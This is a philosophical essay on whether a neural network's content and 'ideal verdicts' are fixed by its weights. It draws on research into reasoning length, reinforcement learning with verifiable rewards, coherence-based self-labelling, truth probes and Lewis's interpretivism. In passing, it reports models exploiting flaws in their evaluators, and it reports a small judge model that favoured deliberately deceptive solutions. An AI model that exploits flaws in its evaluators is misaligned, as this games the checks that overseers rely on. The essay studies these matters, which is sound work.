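Chalmers lets his thinker store the facts about a scenario on a supercomputer. A network needs something similar, but its weights don't determine how to provide it.

The obvious extension is a longer context window. The software has to encode each token's position in the text, and some models do this with a learned table that has one vector for each position. A table with 8,192 rows has no vector for the 8,193rd token. Many other models rotate the vectors for each token by angles that grow with its position. The formula gives angles for any position, but training covered only some of them. An engineer who doubles the window can use the unfamiliar angles, or she can halve every position so that 16,384 tokens fit into the old range. Halving would place the 10,000th token at position 5,000. The two methods use the same weights but produce different activations,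 so the network's verdicts may differ as well.

Extensions of this kind often come with more training. *BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) doubled a model's window from 8,192 to 16,384 tokens, then trained the model at the new length. The resulting model may have reasoned better, but it had different weights.

External memory requires more choices. Merrill and Sabharwal note that an earlier proof about Turing machines gave the transformer a separate memory, while another used unusual encodings of position. In practice, an engineer might store D in a database and let the model search it. But D has to leave out the word "water", so a keyword search for "water" will find nothing. A more sophisticated search engine might return passages about the clear liquid in the lakes, but only by treating that liquid as relevant to "water", and whether XYZ counts as water is the question we wanted the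 network to answer.

Even the first few words of an answer can affect how well a model reasons. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) studies base models, which have been trained only to predict text. It reports that fixing just the first two tokens of a base model's response could bring its reasoning performance close to that of a version trained to reason. Ideal reflection may therefore leave out much of what a model can do if it starts from the opening the model itself would choose, but starting from a better opening requires a standard for "better".

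Someone could reply that duplicates share their running code, so copies with different memory systems aren't duplicates, and no two duplicates have different limits. This is true of the extended systems, but the question is about the original network, which has many possible extensions. A theorist could choose one extension for all networks, and the content would then be narrow in the same trivial way as the digit of pi. If the owner of each copy chooses, the bank's copy and the school's copy could have different ideal verdicts.

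### Does longer reasoning improve the answers?

Longer reasoning has made models better. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) attributes much of the performance of recent reasoning models to longer chains of thought and larger reasoning budgets. *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model's results on AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, kept improving as it computed more before answering.

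More reasoning is not always better, though. *Thinking Past the Answer* studies state-of-the-art models and distinguishes extra reasoning that merely wastes time from extra reasoning that makes a correct answer wrong. *The Deterministic Horizon* reviews one study in which accuracy rises and then falls as reasoning gets longer, and another that found a "sweet spot" for the length of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. It also describes a study of models that abandon lines of reasoning too early, in which the models used 225 percent more tokens for wrong answers than for right ones. That comparison is weak evidence that length itself does harm, because hard problems produce both long reasoning and wrong answers. Stronger evidence comes from comparing several chains sampled for the same question. *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* reports that the shortest of these was often more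 reliable than the longest.

The effect of longer reasoning also depends on the task. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), models kept their high accuracy on standard arithmetic tests as their reasoning got longer. The experimenters then built tasks to look for conditions in which longer reasoning does harm, and accuracy fell on some of them. Because they designed the tasks for this purpose, the results show that such conditions exist but not how common they are.

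*An Asymptotic Theory of Chain-of-Thought in In-Context Learning* (2026) offers a mathematical explanation in a simplified model. Training gives the network a rule for improving its current answer. If the rule has a small systematic error, applying it repeatedly first brings the answer closer to the truth and then amplifies the error. In this part of the theory, the best number of steps is therefore finite, and the answer in the limit is worse than some earlier ones. Better training raises the best number of steps.

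A simple calculation shows why a limit has no built-in tendency towards the truth. Suppose that at each step of its reasoning a model abandons a right answer with probability *a* and a wrong one with probability *b*. In the long run it has the right answer for a share of the time equal to

*b* / (*a* + *b*)

If *a* is 0.02 and *b* is 0.01, that share is one third, even if the model always starts with the right answer. In the long run, the model is more likely to hold the answer that is harder to abandon. For a good reasoner, this will usually be the true answer, because a good reasoner finds errors in the arguments for the others. But a wrong answer can also be hard to abandon, for example because the model has fallen into a loop.

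All of this would hold even if models reasoned well. Suppose that a future model's limit is correct for every question with a known answer. That would be excellent evidence that its limits are reliable on questions of that kind. But we would have learned this by comparing the limits with answers from another source, and we have no such answers about whether the model's concept of water covers XYZ. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* likewise has to use known answers to identify the best stopping point, which it takes to be the earliest point at which measured accuracy is highest.

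### Success in *k* tries

The other option is to define a network's ideal verdicts as the ones it would give after enough further training. The usual way to train a network to reason better is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes several solutions to a problem, a program checks the final answers, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the successful solutions more probable.

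The trained model has different weights, so why should its verdicts tell us about the original network? One answer is that training might only bring out abilities that were already there. Researchers have argued about this since 2025, and their main tool is a measure called pass@*k*, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts is right. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, then

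pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

With *p* = 0.01 and *k* = 256, the probability that every attempt fails is 0.99^256, or about 0.076. A model that is wrong 99 times out of 100 therefore has about a 92 percent chance of getting the right answer at least once. With *p* = 0.0001, the chance is about 2.5 percent.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used mathematics, programming and problems with pictures to compare base models with versions trained in this way. In one experiment they trained a 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 2,000 mathematics problems and tested it on 821 others. The base model solved 10.2 percent of the test problems in one try, and the trained model solved 28.3 percent. With 256 tries, however, the base model solved 69.1 percent and the trained model 63.9 percent. On the 30 problems of the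 2024 AIME, another trained model solved 19 at least once, and its base model solved those 19 and four more.

A base model can reach a right answer by a bad argument, so Yue and colleagues read its reasoning on 25 of the hardest problems in a set of school mathematics questions. The model had produced at least one sound argument for 24 of them. The researchers concluded that this kind of training makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, but doesn't enable it to solve new problems. Training a model to imitate a stronger model's written reasoning did enable it to solve new problems.

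*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) replies that we should count an attempt as a success only if both its reasoning and its answer are correct. It argues that the training does promote correct reasoning by that measure.

Every finite text has some probability under a base model, so the mere possibility of producing a solution can't be the test for whether it is "already in" the model. By that test, every network would already contain every proof and every fallacy. Yue and colleagues concede that with an astronomically large *k* even random tokens would eventually form a correct solution. Wu and colleagues therefore count a question as accessible to a model if the model's probability of success, under a stated sampling procedure, is above some threshold ε, which the weights don't determine.

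### Old abilities or new ones?

The best-known reply to Yue and colleagues is ProRL (2025), an NVIDIA project that trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer than usual. As Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) summarize its claim in *RL Grokking Recipe*, long training can extend what a model can do where the base model performs poorly, notably on puzzles about letters formed in a two-dimensional grid.

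Wu and colleagues, several of whom had worked on ProRL, then tested its models on 3,404 questions, with up to 16,384 attempts at some of them. The second version solved 48 questions that its base model never solved, but failed to solve 175 that the base model had solved at least once. On one hard graph-colouring puzzle, the first version was right 96 percent of the time with a single attempt, compared with 12 percent for the base model, but both reached 100 percent with 2,048 attempts. On three other puzzles, the first version kept its lead up to the largest number of attempts shown. So training added some solutions, but it made a larger number harder to reach.

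Part of the reason lies in how the training algorithm learns. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, explain it for a common method called GRPO. The algorithm gives attempt *i* a reward *r*ᵢ of 1 or 0 and computes its "advantage" over the other attempts at the same problem:

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − *m*) / (σ + ε)

Here *m* is the average reward, σ is the standard deviation, and ε is now a small constant that prevents division by zero. If every attempt fails, each reward equals the average and each advantage is 0. The algorithm then learns nothing from the rewards on that problem, which is the sort that would require a new ability.

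ProRL's progress had stalled after about 3,000 training steps with 16 attempts per problem. When Liu and colleagues increased this to 512 attempts, the model started improving again. They suggest that some apparent limits of the method come from how people have set it up.

Sun and colleagues found a clearer case of a new ability. They wrote programming puzzles in an invented language, based on an old computer game about sorting robots, so that no model could have seen the solutions in training. A 4-billion-parameter model solved none of the puzzles in one family, even with 128 attempts at each. Ordinary training, which rewarded only complete solutions, made no progress. The researchers then gave partial credit for each test that a program passed, and later switched back to the ordinary reward. For about 450 steps after the switch, fewer than 1 percent of programs were fully correct. Then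 the success rate rose sharply, and the model eventually solved the whole family.

Cai and colleagues instead had models imitate a teacher's written reasoning. In each of three rounds, they picked 20 problems that a model could barely solve or could not solve in 256 attempts, and trained it on the teacher's reasoning for those problems. After reinforcement learning, the share of problems that the models could solve in 256 attempts was on average 9.8 percentage points higher than for the base models. Ordinary reinforcement learning had lowered it by 0.5 points.

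Other results from 2026 also suggest that training both draws on abilities a model already has and adds new ones. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The original model could solve all 29 within 64 attempts, although longer training did modestly improve reasoning. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) reports that during ordinary training, a model learned to solve some problems it couldn't solve at first. It argues that a fall in pass@256 can be a side effect of overtraining, so the fall doesn't show that the model has learned nothing new.

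*What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) notes that some gains from training come only from finishing within the token limit. It counts a gain as new knowledge if the base model finished eight attempts and got all of them wrong. This test is generous because a model that already solves a problem 5 percent of the time fails all eight attempts about two times in three. Even so, the paper's subtitle says that training "rarely" extends a model's reach.

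Researchers also disagree about whether training can teach a model to combine skills. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training can build complex reasoning out of subtasks that the model already solves. In *Select and Improve* (2026), a model could solve individual algebra problems but learned to chain three to five of them only if its earlier training had included chains of two.

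These experiments used fairly small open models, with at most 32 billion parameters in Yue and colleagues' tests, so they don't establish the limits of what training can achieve. They suggest that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more reliable at what it could already do occasionally, and that it can add new abilities when researchers provide suitable help.

### What the checker supplies

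Even if the optimists about latent ability are right that everything training brings out was already in the network, that doesn't tell us what the network's ideal verdicts are. Suppose a model answers "no" to the XYZ question 99 times out of 100. By the calculation above, it has a 92 percent chance of answering "yes" at least once in 256 tries, and it will almost certainly answer "no" as well. Both verdicts are in the network, along with arguments for each, so we need a checker to choose between them.

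In mathematics the checker has an answer key, and in programming it has tests. With 256 attempts at a success rate of 1 percent, a model gives about two or three right answers and more than 250 wrong ones, and pass@*k* counts that as a success without saying which attempt was right. If we take the most common answer instead, we may well get a wrong one. (Someone could also reward the network for agreeing with itself, which needs no key but is a different proposal about ideal reflection.)

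The checker must also be very accurate. Wu and colleagues warn that with many attempts, even rare false acceptances can distort the results. A checker that accepts one wrong answer in 10,000 has about a 56 percent chance of accepting at least one in 8,192 wrong attempts. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) makes the related point that when a question has only a few possible answers, or in the extreme case just yes or no, enough attempts will include a right one by accident.

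An answer key for arithmetic can be a problem for narrow content even though the truths of arithmetic are the same for every copy, because the key also settles which arithmetical question the network is answering. A bank that wants an adder will reward 9,000 for "5,999 + 3,001", while a puzzle designer who wants a splus machine will reward 8,990. Neither key contains a mathematical error. Starting from the same weights, the two training runs should produce one network that adds and another that splusses. If we say that only the bank's run *improves* the original network, we assume that the network meant addition all along, which is what Kripke's sceptic asks us to justify.

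The same goes for water. One trainer could reward "yes" to the XYZ question and produce a network with Anna's ordinary concept, while another could reward "no" and produce one with Bea's, which applies only to H2O. Each could claim that she was only bringing out what was already in the network, and pass@*k* results would support both claims.

There is some evidence that the checker matters less than this suggests. Wu and colleagues cite work in which models improved even when the rewards were noisy or spurious. That improvement can't have come from information in the rewards, so it probably reflects tendencies the model already had. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey of the field, concludes that as rewards become less independent of the model, the gains depend more on the base model, the choice of tasks and flaws in the evaluator that the model can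 exploit. The last two are features of the training set-up, so training a network with uninformative rewards may not reveal its own ideal.

The training method matters even when the starting weights and the problems are the same. Wu and colleagues compared two versions of a 7-billion-parameter model, one trained to imitate worked solutions and the other trained by reinforcement learning. On a set of science and mathematics questions called Minerva, the reinforced version solved 40.8 percent in one attempt, against 36.0 percent for the imitating version. With 256 attempts, the imitating version led by 66.9 percent to 55.2. The stopping point matters too. In another of their experiments, a model partway through reinforcement learning could solve more problems from two sets than it could at the start, but by step 300 it could solve fewer.

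The weights therefore don't determine the verdict "after enough training" until somebody specifies the problems, the rewards, the algorithm and the stopping point. If a theorist specifies these once for all networks, identical copies will get the same verdict, but we need a reason to think that her choices reveal what the network meant. If we instead use the training that each copy will actually receive, two companies could download the same file today and have networks that already differ in content because the companies will train them differently next year.

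## Making the network's own judgments consistent

A trainer who rewards some answers and not others brings in her own standards. We might avoid this by starting from what the network already accepts. Networks often accept claims that can't all be true, and each conflict is a reason to change at least one of them. On this proposal, the network's ideal verdict is the one left after we remove the conflicts among its judgments, using only its other judgments to decide what to change.

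Conflicts among a network's judgments are easy to find. Betz and Richardson (2022), in *Judgment aggregation, discursive dilemma and reflective equilibrium*, mention a model that judged Warsaw to be north of Berlin, Berlin north of Paris, and Paris north of Warsaw. They also mention a model called Delphi, which judged it wrong to hurt a cat to save a dog, wrong to hurt the dog to save the cat, and equally wrong to let both die. This second example is less clear, because someone who believes in moral dilemmas may think these judgments need no repair.

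### Credences and principles

A network's judgments come in degrees, called credences. They are probabilistically coherent if they obey the axioms of probability, which require, for instance, that the credences in S and not-S add up to 1. Suppose a network that has accepted D has a credence of 0.60 in "water is XYZ" and 0.55 in "water is not XYZ". If it bet according to these credences, it would pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if water is XYZ, and 55 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it isn't. The two tickets would cost $1.15 together and return $1 whether or not water is XYZ.

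A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a loss. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) proposes a bounded version of the idea as both a definition of understanding and a training objective for language models.

A Dutch book shows that something is wrong with the credences, but not which one to change. If we keep the 0.60 credence in "water is XYZ" and lower the other from 0.55 to 0.40, the verdict is "yes". If we keep the 0.55 instead, the credence in "water is XYZ" falls to 0.45 and the verdict is "no". Averaging 0.60 and 0.45 gives 0.525, a narrow "yes".

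*Are language models rational?* (2024) questions whether these standards apply to language models. People ought to be consistent because they aim to represent a coherent world. A language model learns from text that is generally incoherent, so consistency seems to conflict with what it is supposed to learn. It is also unclear what a model's credences are. A defender of the proposal can concede that the actual network need not be consistent, since the proposal concerns what the network would conclude if it were consistent. But she still needs some measure of the network's confidence.

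She also needs to handle general principles. Nelson Goodman and John Rawls described a method, now known as reflective equilibrium, in which a thinker revises her principles, her judgments about particular cases, or both until they fit together.

Suppose the adder that drops its carries also accepts that adding a positive number always makes a number larger. But it writes that 9,000 + 1,000 is 0, because 9 and 1 make 10 and it drops the 1. It could remove the conflict either by correcting the sum to 10,000 or by restricting the principle to pairs of numbers below 1,000. The first change suits a network that means addition, and the second suits one that means splus.

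Betz and Richardson note that philosophers have not agreed on exactly what reflective equilibrium involves. Beisbart, Betz and Brun offer one formal model of it in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*.

### Three judgments that conflict

An invented example shows how much depends on the details. Let D describe the XYZ-scenario in terms of particles, so that it takes some work to see what is in the lakes. Let L be "the liquid in the lakes and taps has always been XYZ", and let S be "water is XYZ". The network accepts three conditionals:

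- If D, then L.
- If L, then S.
- If D, then not-S.

Together they imply that D is false. But D describes a scenario, which nobody can rule out a priori, so the network must give up at least one of them.

A natural rule is to drop the one it is least confident about. We might measure confidence by the probability of the token "yes" when we ask about each conditional. Or we might put each question in 50 different wordings and count how often the network agrees. Suppose that these measures give slightly different numbers:

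| Measure of confidence | If D, then L | If L, then S | If D, then not-S | Verdict if we drop the weakest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.75 | not-S |
| Agreement across paraphrases | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.72 | S |

With token probabilities, "if L, then S" is dropped and the network keeps "if D, then not-S". With paraphrases, "if D, then not-S" is dropped and the other two conditionals lead to S. The intension of the network's thought that water is XYZ is therefore false at this scenario on the first measure and true on the second.

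The repair rule matters just as much. The argument for S needs two conditionals, so we could multiply their confidences and compare the product with the confidence in "if D, then not-S". With the paraphrase numbers, the product is 0.80 × 0.78, or about 0.62, and the confidence in "if D, then not-S" is 0.72. This rule therefore gives not-S, whereas dropping the weakest conditional gave S.

We could also protect principles that support many other judgments. "If L, then S" may be an instance of a principle that the network also applies to gold, salt and dozens of other substances. Giving up that principle would then change far more judgments than giving up one verdict about XYZ, so this rule could favour S even with the token probabilities.

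Each combination of a measure and a rule gives every copy of the network the same verdict if the researchers use the same wordings. But the weights don't determine which combination to use. Depending on which one we used for every scenario, we could assign the network either Anna's ordinary concept of water or Bea's, which applies only to H2O.

### Models that train on their own inferences

Betz and Richardson hypothesized that such conflicts arise because a model's confidence in each sentence follows the share of authors who assert it. Such a model can become inconsistent even if every author it learns from is consistent. Suppose one author ranks three items in the order *abc*, another *bca* and a third *cab*. Two of the three put *a* before *b*, two put *b* before *c*, and two put *c* before *a*, so the majority opinions form a cycle. Social choice theorists call this kind of conflict a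 discursive dilemma.

To test this, the researchers simulated groups of authors who held consistent views about how to order some items and wrote about them in a simple artificial language. The researchers trained small models from scratch on these texts, then measured each model's degrees of belief by having it fill in missing words. These roughly followed the simulated authors' votes, especially when few authors withheld judgment. The models' inconsistencies were about as frequent and as severe as those in the authors' pooled opinions.

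The researchers then had the models reflect, in a limited sense. They prompted a model with a few sentences that it tended to treat as true, had it continue the text, trained it on the result, and repeated this many times. For comparison, they ran the same loop with texts from the original authors. Training on self-generated texts substantially reduced the inconsistencies and the models' initial overconfidence. The models' beliefs changed less and less until they stabilized, and the beliefs of models that were more coherent at the start changed less overall.

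In *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning* (2023), Betz and Richardson tested a similar procedure on T5 models, using a language with 200 names and two words for the order between them. Even models trained on consistent texts began with incoherent credences, and self-training made those credences more coherent. It also helped the models update their other beliefs on new evidence, roughly as Bayesian theory requires. Without self-training during this stage, the models no longer kept their beliefs coherent overall.

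These experiments are the closest anyone has come to running reflective equilibrium on a network. Betz and Richardson used a very simple artificial language, so they left open whether large models trained on natural language could improve in the same way.

Consistency also leaves much undecided here, because all 200! possible orders of 200 items are consistent. Suppose a model has a credence of two thirds in each judgment of the circle above. Reversing any one of them removes the conflict, and each reversal restores a different author's ranking. The three credences are equal, so they don't favour any author. If the model writes its texts with some randomness, two copies with the same weights could settle on different rankings, and their ideal verdicts would not be narrow. We could instead call the matter indeterminate, but we would be choosing that rule too.

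### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, applied a related idea to much larger models. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization, takes a set of unlabelled claims and searches for the labels, true or false, that best fit together according to the model. It gives a complete set of labels the score

U = α*P* − *I*

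For each claim, the software puts all the other claims and their labels in the prompt and records the log probability that the model gives to that claim's label. *P* is the sum of these log probabilities, so it is high when each label is easy to predict from the rest. *I* counts the logical conflicts, and α sets the balance between *P* and *I*.

The search typically starts with eight random labels. At each step it picks a claim and gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability, given the other labels. It then resolves any conflict by choosing the consistent combination of labels with the highest score. It keeps the change if the total score rises. It may also keep a change that lowers the score, but this becomes less likely as the search goes on.

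The researchers trained Llama models on the resulting labels and compared them with models trained on an answer key. On judging solutions to school mathematics problems, training on the resulting labels gave 77.0 percent accuracy, compared with 78.1 percent for the key. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the figures were 90.9 and 92.0 percent. On judging which of two answers was more helpful and harmless, training on the model's own labels gave 68.0 percent accuracy, compared with 65.5 percent for labels from human annotators.

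Wen and colleagues also made labels with as many errors as the model's own, but placed at random. The model's own labels always worked better. They suspect that these labels were closer to the model's own understanding of the tasks. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to find a network's own concepts, but it also means the procedure may preserve the network's systematic errors.

The method failed on a task that the researchers designed to be impossible. They imagined someone who likes poems about the sun, and asked the model which of two poems was better without mentioning this preference. The labels were no better than guesses. This is a limitation for training a model to do what its users want, but it is the right result for our purposes, because the preference came from the researchers and not from the network.

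The researchers did, however, write the consistency rules, such as that two different answers to a problem can't both be correct. They also set α, starting at 50 and sometimes lowering it to 20 or 30 when the search was too slow. Changing α can change which set of labels scores best. The rules were essential in the helpfulness task because without them, the search almost always gave every claim the same label, which makes each label perfectly predictable from the others.

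Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer a theory of why such methods work. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the whole set, taking each answer in turn and conditioning on the earlier ones:

χ = log₂ P(*a*₁) + log₂ P(*a*₂ | *a*₁) + log₂ P(*a*₃ | *a*₁, *a*₂) + …

The most coherent set of answers may not contain the most probable answer to each question. In their example, a model predicting which sauces someone uses gives a probability of 0.30 to mayonnaise on both burgers and fries. It splits the remaining 0.70 equally among four combinations, in which the burger gets mustard or something else and the fries get ketchup or something else. Mustard is therefore more probable than mayonnaise on the burger (0.35 to 0.30), but mayonnaise on both foods is more probable than any other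 combination (0.30 to 0.175). So even with perfectly coherent credences, someone has to decide which questions the network should answer together.

Qiu and colleagues tried their method on a small Llama model and sets of 100 mathematics problems. In each round, the model re-answered some problems with its answers to others in the prompt. Over 40 rounds, average accuracy rose from 24.9 to 35.6 percent. The average run reached 45.9 percent in its best round, usually about halfway through, but finding the best round requires an answer key. In preliminary tests, some runs collapsed, and the researchers suspect these runs got stuck on answers that were highly coherent but mostly wrong. Mixing in answers the model gave without the later context made collapse less common.

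### Features that look like truth

An older line of work searched for consistency in a network's activations. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, wanted to find out what a model knows without relying on what it writes. They took questions such as "Are cats mammals?", added "Yes" to one copy and "No" to another, and recorded the activations for each. They then trained a probe, a simple formula that turns activations into a number between 0 and 1, to give *p*⁺ for the "Yes" version and *p*⁻ for the "No" version. Training minimized the average of

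[*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two numbers add up to 1, as credences in a claim and its negation should. The second term discourages the probe from giving 0.5 to everything. Burns and colleagues expected this to pick out truth because few other features of a model would be consistent in this way.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can satisfy the condition perfectly by tracking any yes-or-no feature of the questions. For example, a probe could give *p*⁺ = 1 and *p*⁻ = 0 when a question has an even number of letters, and the reverse when the number is odd. Both terms are then zero for every question, although the probe's outputs don't depend on the correct answer. A probe that swaps true and false throughout is also just as consistent, so researchers use known answers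 to decide whether a high output means true or false.

The proof doesn't imply that training will find such probes, so Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments. They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews, then tried to use the probes to tell whether each review was positive. Accuracy fell to chance, 50 percent. Many of the probes had learned to detect which word was at the end.

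In a more realistic test, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, described as an expert on reviews. The probes learned to predict Alice's opinion instead of the tone of the review. In another experiment, Alice had a habit of giving wrong answers about companies because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the probes followed her habit on new texts about companies, although they differed from the other probes only in their random starting values.

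Burns suggested that a model might have only a few truth-like features, so researchers could list them and find the one that represents the model's knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues doubt this because representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict text from the internet, and each set of beliefs may be as consistent as the model's own.

Wen and colleagues replied that mutual predictability provides what simple consistency lacks. Their method scored 90.9 percent on TruthfulQA, against 63.0 for Burns's. But labels can also predict one another because they all follow some other prominent feature. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) found this in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* when they tested several unsupervised methods, including one related to Wen's that takes less computation.

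When a character in the prompt agreed with one of two solutions to a mathematics problem, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points. When the researchers asked for the factual correctness of a set of political statements, nearly every method produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their factual correctness. Combining many probes helped only in some cases.

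Canavan and colleagues also combined solutions to mathematics problems with claims about what is politically right, which may have no agreed answer. The methods assigned about as much confidence to their judgments of the political claims as to those of the mathematical solutions. A procedure that pushes every credence towards 0 or 1 tends to hide the scenarios at which a thought's intension is indeterminate.

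### Consistent and wrong

The philosopher Moritz Schlick objected in 1934 that anyone who takes coherence as the test of truth must accept a well-made fairy tale as true. For epistemic intensions, the worry is about mistakes that reasoning alone should correct. False beliefs about the actual world are harmless, since a network can suspend them and suppose D.

Defenders of coherence have a good reply in the case of arithmetic. A network that rejects 389 × 47 = 18,283 may still accept that 389 × 40 is 15,560, that 389 × 7 is 2,723, and that it can multiply in parts and add the results. It can keep its error only by giving up one of these judgments, and each further check adds to what it would have to give up. This works as long as the network holds the simple steps and principles more firmly than the wrong product. We also need logic to determine which judgments conflict, but the truths of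 logic are the same for every copy of the network.

Defenders can also point out that coherence, as Qiu and colleagues define it, depends on the probabilities the trained model assigns, so an arbitrary fairy tale will score badly even if it contains no contradictions. They tested this with GPT-5's solutions to groups of about five related mathematics problems. Some solutions were honest and others were deliberately wrong but convincing. A judge model with only 0.6 billion parameters gave higher probabilities to the deceptive solutions. But when the researchers measured how much the solutions in a group helped to predict one another, the honest ones scored higher.

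That is good evidence against isolated lies and slips, which are unlikely to predict one another, but not against systematic errors, which do. After ten long sums with dropped carries, an eleventh is easy to predict, so the three-digit adder's answers may fit together very well as values of splus. Answers that follow Bea's concept of water could be just as coherent as answers that follow Anna's, and there is no wrong product to expose either set.

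Qiu and colleagues prove that, among methods of a certain type, relying on the model closest to the process that produced the data maximizes a lower bound on worst-case accuracy. They stress that this doesn't make their method the best in practice. The theorem helps explain why we might trust a coherent set of answers from a model trained on a lot of mostly accurate text. An engineer who typed in the same weights by chance would get the same coherent answers, but she wouldn't have this reason to think them true, because the weights didn't come from training.

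## Fixing the ideal by interpretation or by norms of inference

A network's answers can fit together equally well whether it has Anna's ordinary concept of water or Bea's, which applies only to H2O. A theory of content, which states what makes part of a system be about one thing and not another, might decide between the two. On this proposal, we first work out what the network means and then derive its ideal verdicts from that.

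### Interpreting Karl

In 1974 David Lewis set up the problem with an imaginary man called Karl. We know everything about Karl as a physical system and nothing about what he believes, wants or means. Lewis stressed that he was asking how the physical facts determine the rest, not how we could find it out.

Interpretivists answer that Karl believes and wants whatever the best interpretation attributes to him, and that the best interpretation is roughly the one that makes him most rational. Suppose he picks up an umbrella whenever the sky darkens. This makes sense if he wants to stay dry and expects rain, but not if he wants to stay dry and expects sunshine.

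Donald Davidson, who gave this programme its name, allowed the interpreter to use only Karl's behaviour, while Lewis allowed every physical fact. In his 2025 paper on AI systems, Chalmers describes a computational version in which the interpreter of a neural network starts from its structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history, and any relevant facts about its environment. We can know nearly everything about the algorithm a network runs, so interpreting one is closer to something we could actually do than interpreting Karl is.

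*AI Wellbeing* (2025) applies the idea to language agents, which are programs that use a language model to plan and act. The initial description of one such agent included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. An interpretivist will say the agent really wants the party to happen if attributing that desire to it makes good sense of how it would act in a wide range of situations.

Interpretation offers some help with the three-digit adder, which drops its carries when numbers have more than three digits. Suppose the adder controls an agent that pays invoices. It receives bills for $5,999 and $3,001, writes "5,999 + 3,001 = 8,990" and transfers $8,990. If "+" means splus, the arithmetic is correct, but the agent has no reason to think it owes the splus of the two bills. It may well be better to interpret "+" as addition, since the agent then makes one mistake and otherwise acts sensibly.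 A copy on a puzzle designer's computer would pay invoices in the same way if asked, so the copies don't differ in this respect.

This works only if the best interpretation of a system can attribute mistakes to it. Elliott (2023), in *Radical Misinterpretation*, argues that Lewis's critics often miss this. Lewis took his standards from folk psychology, the tacit principles people ordinarily use to make sense of one another, and these require only that people be rational enough. He thought Bayesian models describe standards we would like to meet but usually don't. So the proposal uses a modest standard of rationality to find the content and a much higher one to derive the ideal verdict from it. Interpretivism supplies only the modest standard, and we still need an account of ideal reasoning for the higher one.

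Lewis also expected folk psychology to settle little about strange cases, because people developed it for everyday use. A network that discusses chemistry but can't drink is surely a strange case, so we should expect some of its contents to be indeterminate.

The standards are the same for all duplicates, since we would apply the same folk psychology to each. Other facts in the interpretation may differ, because Elliott allows the interpreter to know, among other things, Karl's environment and evolutionary ancestry.

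### One calculator among many

In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, Lewis (1983) wants to attribute beliefs in a narrow sense, as states "in the head" that govern behaviour. His example is Kripke's Pierre, who has heard of London under the name "Londres" and believes it is pretty. In other surroundings, Pierre might have heard of Bristol under that name instead. Lewis holds that the interpretation should give Pierre the same beliefs in both cases.

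In the same postscripts, however, Lewis made content depend on others of one's kind. His example was a mass-produced calculator, the Texas Instruments 58C, in which a certain hardware state counts as having the number 6099241494 in register 17. He imagined a defective unit in which that state no longer plays its usual role. If we considered that unit alone, we would have no reason to interpret the state as storing the number. But we interpret the 58C in general, so the defective unit stores the number too. Lewis concluded that what makes someone's states the mental states they are is "not entirely intrinsic".

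This gives us a principled way to call an output an error. If the three-digit adder belongs to a family of models that mostly carry correctly, then "+" means addition throughout the family and the adder is a defective member. But if a puzzle company makes a family of splus machines, and one of them has the same weights as the defective adder, then the answer 8,990 is wrong when the adder gives it and right when the splus machine does.

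Restricting each network's kind to systems with the same weights would make the content narrow again, but then no adder could be a defective member of its kind, and we would lose the advantage of Lewis's idea. Lewis accepts that content is indeterminate when it is unclear which kind matters and different kinds support different interpretations.

### Swapping what the words refer to

Even without strange kinds, rationality may allow too many interpretations. Chalmers, in *Interpretivism and Inferentialism*, calls this a huge problem, because once we have one successful interpretation, we can permute the contents to produce others that are just as good.

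A model of three cities shows how this works. Suppose a network accepts that Oslo is north of Paris, that Paris is north of Rome, and that Rome is in Italy. We can reassign the names so that each refers to a different city, then adjust the predicates to compensate:

| Words | Ordinary interpretation | Permuted interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | Paris | Rome |
| "Rome" | Rome | Oslo |
| "Oslo" | Oslo | Paris |
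| "is in Italy" | applies to Rome | applies to Oslo |
| "is north of" | relates Oslo to Paris, Paris to Rome, Oslo to Rome | relates Paris to Rome, Rome to Oslo, Paris to Oslo |

"Rome is in Italy" is still true, because "Rome" now refers to Oslo and "is in Italy" now applies to Oslo. The network can still infer from "Oslo is north of Paris" and "Paris is north of Rome" that "Oslo is north of Rome", and all three sentences are still true. In general, if the permutation sends *x* to π(*x*), the new predicate F* applies to π(*x*) exactly when the old predicate F applied to *x*. Every sentence the network can build from these words using "not", "and", "every" and the like therefore keeps its truth-value, and every valid inference remains valid.

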